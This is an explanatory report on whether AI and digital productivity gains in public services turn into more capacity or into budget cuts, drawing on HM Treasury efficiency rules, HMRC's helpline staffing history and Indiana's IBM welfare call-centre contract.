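# Whether AI productivity gains in public services become capacity or budget cuts

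## What can happen to time that a public office saves

For decades, governments have bought software to help staff assess claims, answer queries, collect taxes and keep records in less time. They are now buying artificial intelligence (AI), above all generative AI, which drafts and summarises text on request. In March 2025, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). They found that 68% had used generative AI at work, well ahead of formal adoption by their employers, and that 79% of users thought it made them more productive. The respondents came from a paid online panel and judged their own output, so the 79% figure is better evidence of what staff believe than of what their offices gained.

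A time saving is staff time that a tool frees on a task, whether or not anyone puts it to use. It can raise an office's capacity, meaning the amount and quality of work the office can do with its existing staff and tools. It can also lead to a smaller budget and fewer posts. Which of these happens matters a good deal to people who depend on the office, partly because the tools make mistakes that take staff time to find.

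### Where a saved hour can go

The simplest use of saved time is to handle more cases. *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector*, an essay from the British campaign group Connected by Data, argues that services already failing to keep up with demand will use the time to clear their backlogs, without changing staff numbers. Much the same is true of research and policy work, where there is always more to do. On this account, jobs are lost only where demand is steady and staff can meet all of it, as in data entry from paper forms.

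Two Brazilian government offices offer a small example of users getting faster service. After staff took a course in free AI tools, and with people still reviewing the results, average processing time fell from 17.9 to 14.7 days in one office and from 34 to 17 days in the other, according to *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026). The paper promotes its own training method, and its figures are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in the offices may explain part of the fall.

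A worker can also spend the saved hour on a case they already have. Social work is the usual example, because British social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support (Parker, 2026). Parker's article, *Scribe and prejudice?*, covers a study of AI note-taking tools by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and data. Most of the social workers in the study felt that they could use the time saved as they saw fit. In *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, an inquiry by the regulator Social Work England, some respondents reported that less paperwork allowed more contact with clients. Both findings are based on staff accounts, and neither source measured the extra contact.

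Managers can also respond to saved time by cutting posts. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most benefits, cut its most junior administrative staff by more than 36,000, or 63%, between 2010 and 2024. Connected by Data sees this as partial evidence that the easy savings from digitising routine work have already been made.

Staff may keep the time saved. Health service workers told Esnaashari's team in 2023 that AI, used well, could save them a full day a week, and the researchers thought this might strengthen the case for a four-day week. An employer would have to grant a four-day week openly, but staff seem to keep much of their share of saved time informally, and no accounts record it.

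The best evidence that saved time can disappear without raising output comes from South Korea. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026), two economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 workers. They asked separately how AI had changed the time each task took and how much the worker produced compared with before AI. Recent users reported working 3.8% less time on average, but the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, effectively zero. Part of the gain became slack within the working day, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work. Suh and Oh attribute this to jobs with fixed output quotas, where a faster worker has little reason to produce more. The survey covers all sectors and relies on memory, but many public offices have fixed output quotas.

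A saving of 3.8% is about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. In an office of ten people, it adds up to 0.38 of a full-time equivalent (FTE), a measure that counts part-time staff as fractions of a full-time post. A manager cannot cut 0.38 of a post when the time saved is scattered in minutes across ten people's weeks. In an office of about 26, the same saving would add up to one full post, but someone would still have to reassign work to free it. Managers may also avoid looking for savings if they expect to lose the money.

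Rising demands can also absorb the time. Among the AI users whom Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed, 29% said the technology had increased what their employer expected of them, and the researchers say these higher demands may be absorbing the time saved. More than half of South African users reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than 20% in Britain, the United States and the European Union. In Britain, at least, the worry is more about future demands. One team leader in the social work study expected that managers might later respond to the time saving with bigger caseloads or quicker appointments.

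### Cash-releasing and non-cash-releasing savings

HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025) sets the rules for how British central government bodies count their savings. Departments have agreed to find almost £14bn of efficiency gains by 2028-29. The framework defines efficiency as spending less for the same or greater output, or getting more output for the same spending, so a decision to spend less and achieve less does not qualify.

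Productivity is output per unit of input, such as correct decisions per staff hour. It can rise even as a service shrinks. If an office halves its staff and loses only a quarter of its output, output per worker rises by 50%. The Treasury would count this as higher productivity but not as an efficiency gain.

A cash-releasing saving lowers what an activity costs, so that money can move elsewhere or return to the treasury. A non-cash-releasing saving yields more or better output for the same budget. The Treasury's guidance describes the distinction as "one of choice". The same improvement is cash-releasing if somebody cuts the budget and holds output level, and non-cash-releasing if the budget stays the same and output rises.

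The guidance attaches conditions to both. Departments must count savings net of the cost of achieving them. The savings must be repeatable every year, must not harm performance or outcomes, and must not cause unplanned costs elsewhere in the department, in other departments or in local government. The condition on unplanned costs covers only public bodies, so hours or money that a claimant loses count only under the general condition about outcomes.

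Better service is also harder to report than cheaper service. The Treasury treats quicker answers to the public as a qualitative benefit, which departments should evaluate but which falls outside this reporting system. The UK Cabinet Office also states in *Government efficiencies and savings (2022/23)* (2025) that higher quality does not deliver a cashable saving. An office that spends its saved hours on longer conversations with clients may therefore show little gain in the figures that finance officials collect.

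### An office of ten

The Treasury gives the example of an office where ten staff answer 100 queries an hour. A new IT system lets the same staff answer 150, which cuts the staff time per query from six minutes to four.

If the budget stays the same, the office answers 150 queries an hour. The Treasury uses this outcome to illustrate a non-cash-releasing saving. The extra capacity is a gain only if another 50 people an hour have queries, or if there is a backlog.

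If the office holds output at 100, it needs only about 6.7 FTE, and the budget can fall by the cost of 3.3 posts minus the cost of the system. For illustration, if a post costs £40,000 a year and the system costs £100,000 a year to run, removing 3.3 posts saves about £133,000 a year, or about £33,000 after paying for the system.

A third possibility, not in the Treasury's example, is that the office keeps all ten staff, still answers 100 queries, and spends the freed third of its staff time checking answers before they go out. That allows two minutes of checking per query. Output and spending on staff stay the same, so a simple count of queries would show no gain. Whether there is a gain depends on how many mistakes the checking prevents.

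### Errors that reach users

The number of errors that reach users is the number of cases multiplied by the error rate and by the share of errors that checks miss. In an invented example, the old process gets 10% of answers wrong, and a colleague's glance before sending catches 60% of those errors and misses 40%. At 100 queries an hour, four wrong answers an hour reach users. The new system halves the error rate to 5%.

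| Invented example | Queries per hour | Staff (FTE) | Error rate | Share checks miss | Errors reaching users per hour | Correct answers per staff hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old process | 100 | 10 | 10% | 40% | 4 | 9.6 |
| New system, same staff, no checks | 150 | 10 | 5% | 100% | 7.5 | 14.3 |
| New system, fewer staff, no checks | 100 | 6.7 | 5% | 100% | 5 | 14.3 |
| New system, a third of staff time on checks | 100 | 10 | 5% | 20% | 1 | 9.9 |

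The new system makes mistakes in 5% of answers, half the staff's rate of 10%, but without checkers more mistakes reach the public. Under the old process, checkers let through 40% of the staff's mistakes, so 4% of the answers that reached the public were wrong. An unchecked tool does better than that only if its error rate is below 4%. At 3%, three wrong answers an hour would reach the public instead of four.

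The case is less clear when the office also takes on more work. If it handles 150 queries an hour with an error rate of 3%, it gives 4.5 wrong answers an hour, slightly more than before. Each person's risk of a wrong answer has still fallen from 4% to 3%, and 50 more people an hour get an answer. That seems worthwhile if those people would otherwise have waited, but not if the extra queries were trivial.

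Correct answers per staff hour is a sensible measure of productivity, but it ranks the options almost in reverse. Checking raises the figure only from 9.6 to 9.9, while dropping the checks raises it to 14.3. A wrong answer counts the same as no answer under this measure, but a wrong answer about someone's rent money is usually worse.

The table's weakest assumption is that checkers miss 20% of errors. People who check a machine tend to assume that it is right (automation bias), and they may check less as its answers improve. In this example, the checked office does better than the old process as long as its checkers miss fewer than 80% of the errors. Some social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute study spent a few minutes checking an AI transcript and others spent hours, and Parker argues that employers should set aside the saved time for this review. The errors the social workers caught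 ranged from gibberish in place of names to false reports that a client had suicidal thoughts. A slight but persistent gender bias in summaries would be harder to notice than either.

Few studies supply the numbers that such a calculation needs. Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, reports on an Ada Lovelace Institute briefing which found that most studies measure time or cost but not what happened to the service. The briefing recommends tracking error rates as well. Some of the time figures are also unreliable. Parker (2026), in *Measuring up*, points out that some studies ask workers to estimate the time they saved without letting them answer that a task took longer.

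Error exposure covers how many wrong decisions reach users, how much each one harms them, and how long each takes to correct. Suppose the old office sent out four wrong answers an hour and corrected each in two weeks. Each hour of work then left users living with mistakes for a total of eight weeks. A tool with a 3% error rate and no checkers sends out three an hour, but if the staff who made corrections have gone and each correction now takes six weeks, the total is 18 weeks.

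Errors do the most harm to vulnerable users, meaning people who rely on a service for income or care and have little means to absorb or contest a mistake. A missing benefit payment that is a nuisance to somebody with savings can put somebody without them into rent arrears. Contesting the mistake takes time and confidence, and increasingly an internet connection. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), estimates that 20% of its customers, roughly 7 million people, could need help to use its digital services, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC customer service* (2024). An office that removes its checkers and waits for complaints relies on its users to find errors, and the people who lose most from an error are often the least able to do so.

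### Backlogs and failure demand

The reduced office of 6.7 staff can answer exactly 100 queries an hour. If demand rises to 110, ten queries an hour go unanswered, and the backlog grows by 350 in a 35-hour week. After ten weeks it reaches 3,500, a full week's work for the whole office. A new query then waits a week before anyone reads it, and the wait keeps growing. The office that kept its ten staff could handle the same rise without a backlog.

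The same thing happens if the system performs worse than promised. Suppose it lets ten people answer 120 queries an hour instead of 150. The remaining 6.7 staff then answer 80, and the backlog grows by 20 an hour even if demand stays the same. A government takes this risk when it books a saving in advance, removing money or posts before anyone has shown that the change meant to replace them works.

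In an essay, Connected by Data argues more generally for some slack, because a service running close to its limit cannot recover from a small upset. The essay repeats a secondhand story in which a government AI team asked family doctors whether they would like a tool to reduce missed appointments. The doctors said no, because they used the gaps to catch up on paperwork and on appointments that had overrun.

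Failure demand is the extra contacts and complaints that arise when a service does not get something right the first time. The idea comes from John Seddon, who had studied calls to service centres. The Open University's *Is some demand unnecessary?* puts the share of such calls at up to 80% in some centres. Errors can therefore use up time that an office saves, because staff have to deal with the extra contacts.

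Suppose each wrong answer brings two further contacts. In the old office, four errors an hour account for eight of the 100 queries, and the other 92 are new. In the smaller office, with no checks and an error rate of 5%, repeat contacts raise the total from 92 to about 102 an hour, because staff also get some of the repeat contacts wrong. The office can answer 100, so it falls behind by about two an hour, not counting calls about late answers. With a third of staff time spent on checks, the total is only about 94.

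In this example the cut still saves the office 3.3 posts, and an extra 0.15 of a post would be enough to handle the 102 repeat queries. Most of the loss falls on people who were given wrong answers. A manager who watches only the staff budget could therefore remove the checkers, deal with the complaints and report a success.

Actual levels of failure demand can be far higher than eight in 100. HMRC estimated that 72% of calls to its telephone lines in 2023-24 were failure demand, up from 65% in 2018-19, according to *Taxpayers let down by poor HMRC customer service*, a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British central government. A Treasury minister's answer to the House of Lords, on Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2025) page, gives 76% for 2024-25. These figures overstate how much of the work HMRC caused by its mistakes, because they include customers' own errors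 and calls from people who could in theory have found the answer online.

### Cut or reinvested

The public may not lose the 3.3 posts cut from the office of ten. Treasury guidance allows money from a cash-releasing saving to go to other priorities, be reinvested or return to the Exchequer, the government's central account. If the department spends the money on 3.3 new posts in its appeals team, the query desk's budget is cut, the department has reallocated money, and the Treasury's total spending is unchanged. "Cut" and "reinvested" therefore mean little without saying whose budget they refer to.

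Under the guidance, an office that negotiates a lower local property tax bill on its building cannot claim an efficiency saving, because another part of the public sector loses the revenue. If one department builds an IT system that saves money in others, both the builder and the beneficiaries may record the gain, with checks against counting it twice. The guidance has no similar rule for gains that an office makes at the expense of households.

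Britain tried reinvestment on a large scale after 2004, when the government accepted the recommendations of a review by Sir Peter Gershon and set a target of £21.5bn a year in efficiency gains by 2007-08. About two thirds of that was meant to release resources for the "front line", according to the National Audit Office's *Progress in improving government efficiency* (2006). The auditors named an unintended fall in service quality as the programme's biggest risk, and there is some sign that it happened. *Front Line Desk Jockeys*, a blog post by the TaxPayers' Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes, cites a parliamentary committee's finding that savings at the Department for Work and Pensions had lengthened the average wait for an unemployment benefit claim from 11 days to 16.

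By September 2006 departments had reported 45,551 posts cut, nearly five times as many as the 9,412 moved to the front line. The National Audit Office's *The Efficiency Programme* (2007) gave substantial assurance on the cuts but only partial assurance on the moves. Some of the moves were projections, and departments had no agreed definition of a front-line role. Of the £13.3bn in gains reported by then, the auditors judged that 26% fairly represented efficiencies, 51% were uncertain, and 23% might be substantially wrong.

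Removed posts show up on the payroll, but it is harder to check whether posts were "moved to the front line", because each department chooses what to call the front line. The payroll can also mislead if agency staff or outside contractors take over the work of a removed post, so the auditors asked departments to disclose any such replacements for the posts they reported as cut.

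## Britain's online services and tax helplines after 2010

After 2010 the British government counted on online services to let a much smaller staff do the same work. Its Civil Service Reform Plan projected that the civil service would be about 23% smaller by 2015, with 380,000 people. In November 2012 the Government Digital Service, the unit in charge of putting public services online, estimated in its *Digital Efficiency Report* that moving central government's transactions online would save £1.7bn to £1.8bn a year.

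### How the forecast worked

Central government ran more than 650 services for transactions such as filing a tax return, renewing a licence or claiming a benefit, at a cost of £6bn to £9bn a year. People still completed over 250 million transactions a year by phone, by post or in person, and these cost far more to handle than online ones. The agency that ran driving tests, for example, spent £6.62 on a postal transaction, £4.11 on a phone call and 22p on an online transaction.

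To make the estimate, the analysts took 17 services that had already moved at least partly online and worked out how much each had saved for every percentage point of its transactions that shifted. Services with more than eight million transactions a year had saved about £320,000 a year per point, and those with under a million about £60,000. The analysts then sorted all the other services by size, type of transaction, type of customer and current online use, and multiplied the saving per point by the number of points each still had to move online.

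The savings estimate was based on every service with more than 10,000 transactions a year moving 82% of them online. Vehicle tax, for example, had 43.6 million transactions a year, 47% of them online, so its online share would have to rise by 35 percentage points. Using the average for large services alone, that shift would save about £11m a year. The estimated total across government was £1.8bn, with a 95% confidence interval of £1.4bn to £2.2bn.

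As a check, the analysts made a second estimate from departments' accounts. They estimated what 13 departments spent on transactions and how much of the work went through each channel, then applied the relative cost of online, phone and face-to-face contact. This gave £1.7bn, close to the first estimate, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the second method took some of its cost ratios from the same case studies. The result also varied widely with the ratios used, from £1.4bn with ratios taken only from the case studies to £3.7bn with ratios adapted from a study of local councils.

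The 82% is the share of British adults whom research had found to be online and able to use a simple digital service. The analysts conceded that services for older, disabled or poorer people might fall short of that figure. They also had little evidence on such services. Ten of the 17 case studies covered services for businesses, and only three covered services for what the analysts called "challenged" consumers: free school meals, unemployment benefit claims and prison visits. For that group, the confidence interval on the saving per point ran from £30,000 to £280,000.

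The headline figure excluded the cost of building the new services and moving people onto them, which the analysts called "not trivial". It included savings that departments had already planned, so not all of the savings were new. About 35% would go to users of self-funding services through lower fees rather than to the Treasury. The analysts also assumed that quality would not fall. They estimated separately that users might save time worth up to £1.8bn a year, but they did not value the time that people who still needed the phone might lose.

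Staff costs accounted for 78% of the expected saving. At about £36,000 a post, the analysts put this at a minimum of 40,000 full-time equivalent posts. They warned that savings on staff "can often be difficult to realise in practice". Their best example of a staff saving was the driving test agency, which cut the staff handling bookings from 400 in 2003 to 75 in 2012, as more than three quarters of bookings moved online. But booking a test is a simple, uniform task, unlike many of the questions people bring to government. The Government Digital Service's *The Digital Efficiency report* (2012), a blog post announcing the forecast, predicted that any revision would be upwards.

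### Savings and headcount after the forecast

In a later report on staff costs across central government, the National Audit Office said it had seen "little evidence" that departments were making the savings they expected from digital services, according to Computer Weekly's *Digital services not saving government departments money, says NAO*. The civil service had still shrunk by 18%, to 405,000 people at the end of 2014, compared with a planned cut of 23%. Most of the reduction therefore seems to have come from something other than the new online services, and departments could not rely on those services to cover for the people who had left.

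The staff cuts were later reversed. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026), an annual review by a London think tank, shows that the civil service was smallest in mid-2016 and has grown every year since. By the third quarter of 2025 it had 520,440 staff, 35% more than at the low point. The auditors' figures imply about 494,000 in 2010, so the service is now roughly 5% larger than before the cuts, if both sources count staff in the same way. The institute attributes most of the growth to Brexit and the pandemic, but finds the rest harder to explain because ministers kept promising a smaller service. Growth slowed to 1% in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

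The lost junior posts did not return. The two most junior grades fell from more than 224,000 people in 2010 to 119,000, while the number of senior managers and policy staff just below the top grade rose by 132%. The institute attributes this partly to the automation of administrative work and partly to departments promoting staff whose pay they could not otherwise raise. Digitisation may therefore have removed some clerical posts permanently, but the pay bill did not fall in proportion because the posts that replaced them cost more.

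### HMRC's staff cuts of 2010 to 2015

HMRC had reason to be confident about moving taxpayers online. By 2012 more than 80% of transactions in the main business taxes were digital, and the *Digital Efficiency Report* credited this with cutting over 2,700 full-time equivalent posts in five years. Personal tax was different because it involves tens of millions of individuals, many of whom phone HMRC.

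HMRC cut its personal tax staff from 26,000 to 15,000 between 2010-11 and 2014-15, according to a 2016 National Audit Office report. The annual cost of the work fell by £257m. HMRC planned to automate more of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages. It also planned to move staff between services as needed and to move taxpayers from phone and post to online accounts.

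Service held up or improved until 2013-14. That year HMRC introduced an automated phone system and paperless tax returns, and expected calls to fall towards the end of the period. Demand for phone advice did not fall, but the budget had already been cut before the expected savings arrived. To stay within it, HMRC released 5,600 personal tax staff in 2014-15, about half of the whole reduction. HMRC later told the auditors that it had been over-optimistic about the combined effect of its changes and had allowed too little contingency in its plans.

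In 2014-15 HMRC handled 71% of call attempts, and it met its 80% target in only ten weeks of the year. Over the next seven months average waits tripled. In the deadline week for paper returns in October 2015, callers waited 47 minutes on average to ask about Self Assessment, the system in which self-employed people and some others report their own income.

HMRC then recruited 2,400 people to the helpline, more than two fifths of the number it had let go the year before. The average wait was five minutes in the deadline week for online returns in January 2016. The quick recovery suggests that the staff shortage had caused most of the problem.

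PAYE records also suffered when HMRC moved staff from maintaining them to its call centres. Unresolved discrepancies rose from 2.4 million in March 2014 to 4.6 million a year later, and in 3.2 million of these, employees risked having paid the wrong amount of tax. Some of them would presumably have had to contact HMRC to sort it out, adding to the queue. By December 2015 the extra recruits had helped to bring the number of discrepancies below 3 million.

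### What callers paid

The auditors estimated that calling the taxes helpline cost the public £63m in 2012-13 and £97m in 2015-16. IBTimes UK broke the 2015-16 figure down into £66m for time spent waiting, £21m for time talking to staff, and £10m for the calls themselves. The auditors valued people's time at HMRC's own average of £17 an hour, so the £66m represents nearly four million hours on hold. Call charges had fallen because HMRC had switched to local-rate numbers.

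Callers' costs rose by £34m, or £4 for every £1 that HMRC saved on answering calls, which implies that HMRC saved about £8.5m on the helpline. HMRC's accounts recorded that saving, but no public body had to record the extra cost to callers. The ratio does not count people who gave up or the cost of wrong tax bills. It also covers only the phone line, not the whole £257m, so it does not show that the public lost more from the staff cuts overall than the Treasury gained.

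Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, accepted that HMRC's strategy made sense but said the department had got its timing "badly wrong". It is harder to judge whether calls would have fallen enough if HMRC had waited.

### Fewer calls and longer ones

Later figures suggest that even a real fall in calls saves less staff time than a forecast might assume. The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024) found that HMRC's advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022-23 than in 2019-20, but the average call took 21% longer, at 13 minutes 48 seconds. Advisers therefore spent only 6% less time on calls. If HMRC had cut its advisers by 22% to match the fall in calls, it would have had about 17% fewer adviser hours than the calls required.

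The auditors offered several possible reasons for the longer calls. Online services may be handling the simple questions and leaving advisers the hard ones, advisers may have become less efficient, or people may save up several problems for when they get through. More people also had complicated tax affairs, such as several jobs at once, and frozen tax thresholds brought more people into the tax system.

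The online services had gaps too. In 2024, people with two jobs still had to call or write to split their tax-free allowance between the jobs. When the auditors tested HMRC's automated online assistant, about half of their sample queries would have needed an adviser. In HMRC's 2022 survey, 69% of people who had used both the phone and the website said they phoned because they could not resolve the issue online.

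In 2021 the Treasury asked HMRC to save £75m a year on customer service by 2024-25. HMRC had managed £53m by 2023-24, but by then the government had raised the target to £149m, according to City AM's *Spending watchdog says HMRC in 'declining spiral'*. Frontline customer service staff fell by 9% between 2019-20 and 2023-24, mostly because another department was taking over tax credits. Staff in personal tax fell by only 4%.

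In 2023-24 HMRC was short of staff and took £20m from its transformation programme to hire temporary workers. The programme was meant to reduce the need for staff.

The call figures in the table below come from the National Audit Office, Ward's (2024) Bloomberg article on its audit, and *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26* (2026) by ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales. The accountancy firm RSM UK compiled the waiting times for the first three years, and ICAEW reported those for later years.

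| Year | Calls received | Average wait for an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 2021-22 | 35m | 12 min 22 s |
| 2022-23 | 38m | 16 min 24 s |
| 2023-24 | 36.5m (projected) | about 23 min |
| 2024-25 | 33.5m | 18 min 38 s |
| 2025-26 | 29.1m | 12 min 35 s |

In 2018-19 the average wait had been five minutes. HMRC measures the wait only from the end of its automated messages, according to a Treasury minister's answer on Parallel Parliament, so callers spend longer on the phone than these figures suggest. Callers waited a combined 798 years in 2022-23, more than double the 365 years of 2019-20.

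### Closing the helplines

HMRC then set out to take fewer calls. By 2023-24 it was turning away nearly a third of them with a recorded message that pointed people to its website, and it ended some of these calls after the message. It did not know how many of those people then solved their problem online. It also closed the Self Assessment helpline for three months in 2023, which freed 350 staff for other lines and the backlog of post.

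HMRC judged the closure a success because people still filed their returns and paid their tax. The auditors were less satisfied, because HMRC had not estimated the effect on customers beforehand and its evaluation left out the views of outside organisations. HMRC also expected its published phone results to improve, since calls that people could not make would not count as unanswered.

At the start of 2024-25 HMRC needed to cut its customer service workforce by 14% during the year to stay within budget. It forecast that even if every planned change worked, it would have 950 fewer staff than it needed to meet its targets. In March 2024 it announced that it would close the Self Assessment line from April to September and impose other restrictions, which together would release about 520 staff. The public, the press and professional bodies objected, and HMRC withdrew the plan a day later.

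HMRC remained short of staff. Between April and June 2024 it answered only 57.5% of attempts to reach an adviser, and the average wait was 27 minutes, according to ICAEW. In May the government had found £51m to bring the helplines back to their target of 85%. Richard Wild of the Chartered Institute of Taxation, a professional body, told Tax Journal that HMRC had reportedly been told to find at least £116m of new savings in the same year. Wild thought the £51m only slowed the cuts.

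### Who lost most, and HMRC's defence

HMRC never measured how the losses fell across different groups, so the evidence is indirect. Self Assessment callers had some of the longest waits, averaging 37 minutes in 2023-24 according to figures published by Parallel Parliament, compared with about 23 minutes across HMRC. People whose problems could not be solved online had to wait on the phone or write to HMRC. Late repayments strained the finances of some individuals and small businesses.

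People who cannot easily use the internet were probably worst off, because the website was no alternative for them. HMRC acknowledged after the 2023 helpline closure that vulnerable customers had needed more support than it gave them. Tax advice organisations, which had little warning, took on some of the work as demand for their help rose.

HMRC's main defence is that online services are better for most people and free up advisers to help those who need them. Its surveys support the first claim. In the first 11 months of 2023-24, 83% of respondents who had used a digital service were satisfied, against 43.5% of those who had phoned, though this is partly because people with simple tasks are more likely to go online. The second claim holds only if HMRC keeps the advisers whose time is freed up, which it did not do in 2014.

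HMRC also argues in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) that it should not staff its lines for every call, because calls bunch around deadlines and enough advisers for the peaks would be underused for the rest of the year. This is a good reason to aim for 85%, but it does not explain why HMRC answered only two thirds of attempts over the first 11 months of 2023-24 as a whole.

HMRC reported in 2018 that its research had found no causal link between poor phone service and people failing to comply with tax rules. The research was inconclusive, and it concerned the Treasury's losses, not the callers'. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also partly excused HMRC in February 2024, when it concluded that the Treasury had not funded the service standards HMRC had promised.

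### Recovery and the AI contracts

In 2025-26 HMRC answered 85.1% of attempts to reach an adviser, meeting its target for the first time since 2017-18. Over the first four months of 2026-27 it answered 88.4%, with an average wait of 11 minutes, according to its monthly data (HMRC, 2026). HMRC attributes the improvement to better online services and guidance, and to extra funding that let it put more advisers on the phones.

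It is hard to separate the causes of the 13% fall in calls to HMRC in 2025-26. The shift online that HMRC expected by 2015 seems to be happening, as 78% of contacts were digital or automated, up from 65% five years earlier. But people also redial less when their calls are answered, and tax credits, which prompted many calls, closed in April 2025. HMRC still estimates that its website could have dealt with about two thirds of the calls its advisers take, much the same share as two years before. The auditors noted in 2024 that such estimates ignore callers who need help using the website.

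People who get through to HMRC often do not get their query resolved. Phone callers in the first four months of 2026-27 were much less satisfied than online users, at 57% against 81%, and 62% said they had finished their business in one contact. In a 2024 study by ICAEW and the Chartered Institute of Taxation, tax agents (the accountants and advisers who act for taxpayers) fully resolved their query in only 34% of the cases where they reached somebody. The two bodies repeated the study in 2026, and ICAEW's *Agents continue to report low resolution rates when contacting HMRC* (2026) reports better access but little improvement in resolution.

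HMRC now hopes AI will help with both. It appointed its first Chief AI Officer in April 2026. A month later it announced a new contact centre platform under a ten-year, £500m contract with the IT firm Capgemini, according to Computer Weekly's *Capgemini wins another 10-year HMRC deal*. ITPro's *HMRC continues digital transformation drive with Capgemini AI deal* reports that the software is meant to let more callers serve themselves, simplify complex enquiries and give contact centre managers live information.

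In October HMRC chose the software company Salesforce for a 15-year contract worth up to £2bn (Ingham, 2026, *HMRC hands Salesforce 15-year contract to bring AI into tax services*). Salesforce's AI agents will sort incoming queries, do routine administration and pass complex cases to specialists. The company promises that trained HMRC staff will oversee every decision about a taxpayer. HMRC recently apologised for anti-fraud checks that hurt some Child Benefit claimants, so it has reason to hold Salesforce to this promise.

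HMRC is increasing its grants to charities that help people who cannot use digital services. IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Awards £11.18M to 17 Organisations* (2026) puts the new round at £11.18m for 2027 to 2030. That is about £1.60 over the whole period for each of the seven million people who may need help. HMRC itself gave extra support to around 210,000 customers in 2025-26.

HMRC as a whole is growing, mainly because it is hiring staff to collect more tax, and it plans to meet its phone target every year to 2029-30 under its budget settlement. It had no such protection in 2014. However, the target counts answered calls, whether or not they solve the caller's problem. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026) reports that HMRC must find £886m in efficiencies by 2028-29, about 15% of its planned spending and a larger share than any other department. The new systems will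 go live in phases, starting only in 2026-27. If they reduce calls more slowly than HMRC expects, it will again have to choose between meeting its budget and keeping its advisers.

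## Indiana's replacement of caseworkers with call centres

In 2007 Indiana began replacing face-to-face welfare casework with online forms and call centres run by IBM. A family could lose its food benefits because a call went unanswered, whereas people who could not get through to HMRC mostly lost time, and some paid the wrong tax. Indiana cancelled the contract two years later, by which time the new system covered counties with about half of the state's caseload.

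### The old system and the case against it

Indiana's Family and Social Services Administration ran three programmes for people on low incomes: food stamps (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP), cash assistance for families with children, and Medicaid, which pays medical bills. The federal government funds these programmes wholly or in part, and the states run them. In Indiana, each local caseworker had a list of families, met them in person and guided them through the whole application. The economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer describe this arrangement in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), a study of what happened when it ended.

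Applicants already had to list every source of income and every expense, supply documents to prove them, and usually attend an interview. They also had to renew their claim, typically every 12 months for Medicaid, every six to 12 months for food stamps and every six months for cash assistance. A caseworker who knew the family could ask for a missing payslip before it became a reason to refuse the claim.

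Governor Mitch Daniels, elected in November 2004, called Indiana's welfare system "America's worst welfare system". The Indiana Court of Appeals' *State v. Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp* (2014) sets out the state's reasons for changing it. Indiana had the worst record in the country for moving welfare recipients into work, and it faced penalties if it failed to meet federal guidelines. Analysts had also found that people were making more than two million unnecessary trips to welfare offices a year.

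State officials also worried that personal relationships between caseworkers and recipients invited fraud. In one case, a caseworker had colluded with members of an Indianapolis church congregation to take $62,000 in food stamps and cash assistance. The evidence that the state's administration was unusually bad was weaker than the evidence that its work placement was poor. Indiana's food stamp error rates in 2007 were slightly above the national average but below those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

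### The contract and the staff

On 27 December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3bn contract with IBM, which led a group of firms. The aims, as listed in the Indiana Supreme Court's *State v. Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp* (2016), included central call centres, paperless records, better fraud controls, more recipients in work and lower administrative costs. The state expected to save money by handling applications in one statewide operation instead of in each county's office, and expected clients to make fewer trips. IBM also promised to help bring 1,000 new full-time jobs to the state, so Indiana was not simply trying to cut employment.

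About 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. The state's own welfare workforce shrank by about two thirds before anyone knew whether the new process needed fewer people. Much of the reduction came from workers changing employer, a type of change that British auditors later asked departments to disclose when they reported posts as cut. The state kept the final decision on each case, in line with federal rules on which tasks public employees must do.

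Indiana modelled its plan on one in Texas that was already going wrong. Texas hired the consultancy Accenture in 2005 to computerise eligibility decisions for children's health insurance. After a trial in two counties wrongly ended thousands of cases, Texas cancelled the contract in 2007, the year Indiana's first counties switched. Florida replaced caseworkers with online questionnaires in 2004 and cut its welfare staff. It then asked thousands of community organisations, with little funding or training, to give clients computer access and help with casework.

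### How a missing document ended a claim

IBM first helped to process cases under the old procedures in every county. It then switched 12 mostly rural counties to the new system in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and 20 in May 2008. In these 59 counties, people applied online or by phone, faxed in their documents and had a phone interview with a call centre worker. The Nation magazine calls this "remote eligibility". Software put each task in a queue, so applicants spoke to a different operator every time they called, and nobody was responsible for a whole case.

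Calls soon overwhelmed the centres, and tens of thousands went unanswered. Many operators had too little training. IBM also wanted every record to be electronic, so existing recipients had to resubmit documents that the state already held on paper. About 11,000 documents were awaiting processing in December 2007. By early 2009 nearly 283,000 had gone missing, according to Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which Wu and Meyer cite.

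Applicants could be denied benefits over a single missing document, whether they had failed to send it or the centre had lost it. Staff often treated a mistake as a refusal to cooperate, and the notices did not say what the mistake was, so some people could not tell what to correct. When an eligible person loses a benefit because a step in the paperwork fails, it is a wrongful denial for procedural reasons. Unlike the people later accused of fraud through Michigan's computer system, these applicants were not told to repay money, but they still lost their income or health cover.

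IBM's performance targets required it to process applications on time, and a refusal counted as a processed application. Call centre workers who were far behind sometimes recommended denying claims early to make their figures look better. The applicant then had to reapply or appeal, and either could take months.

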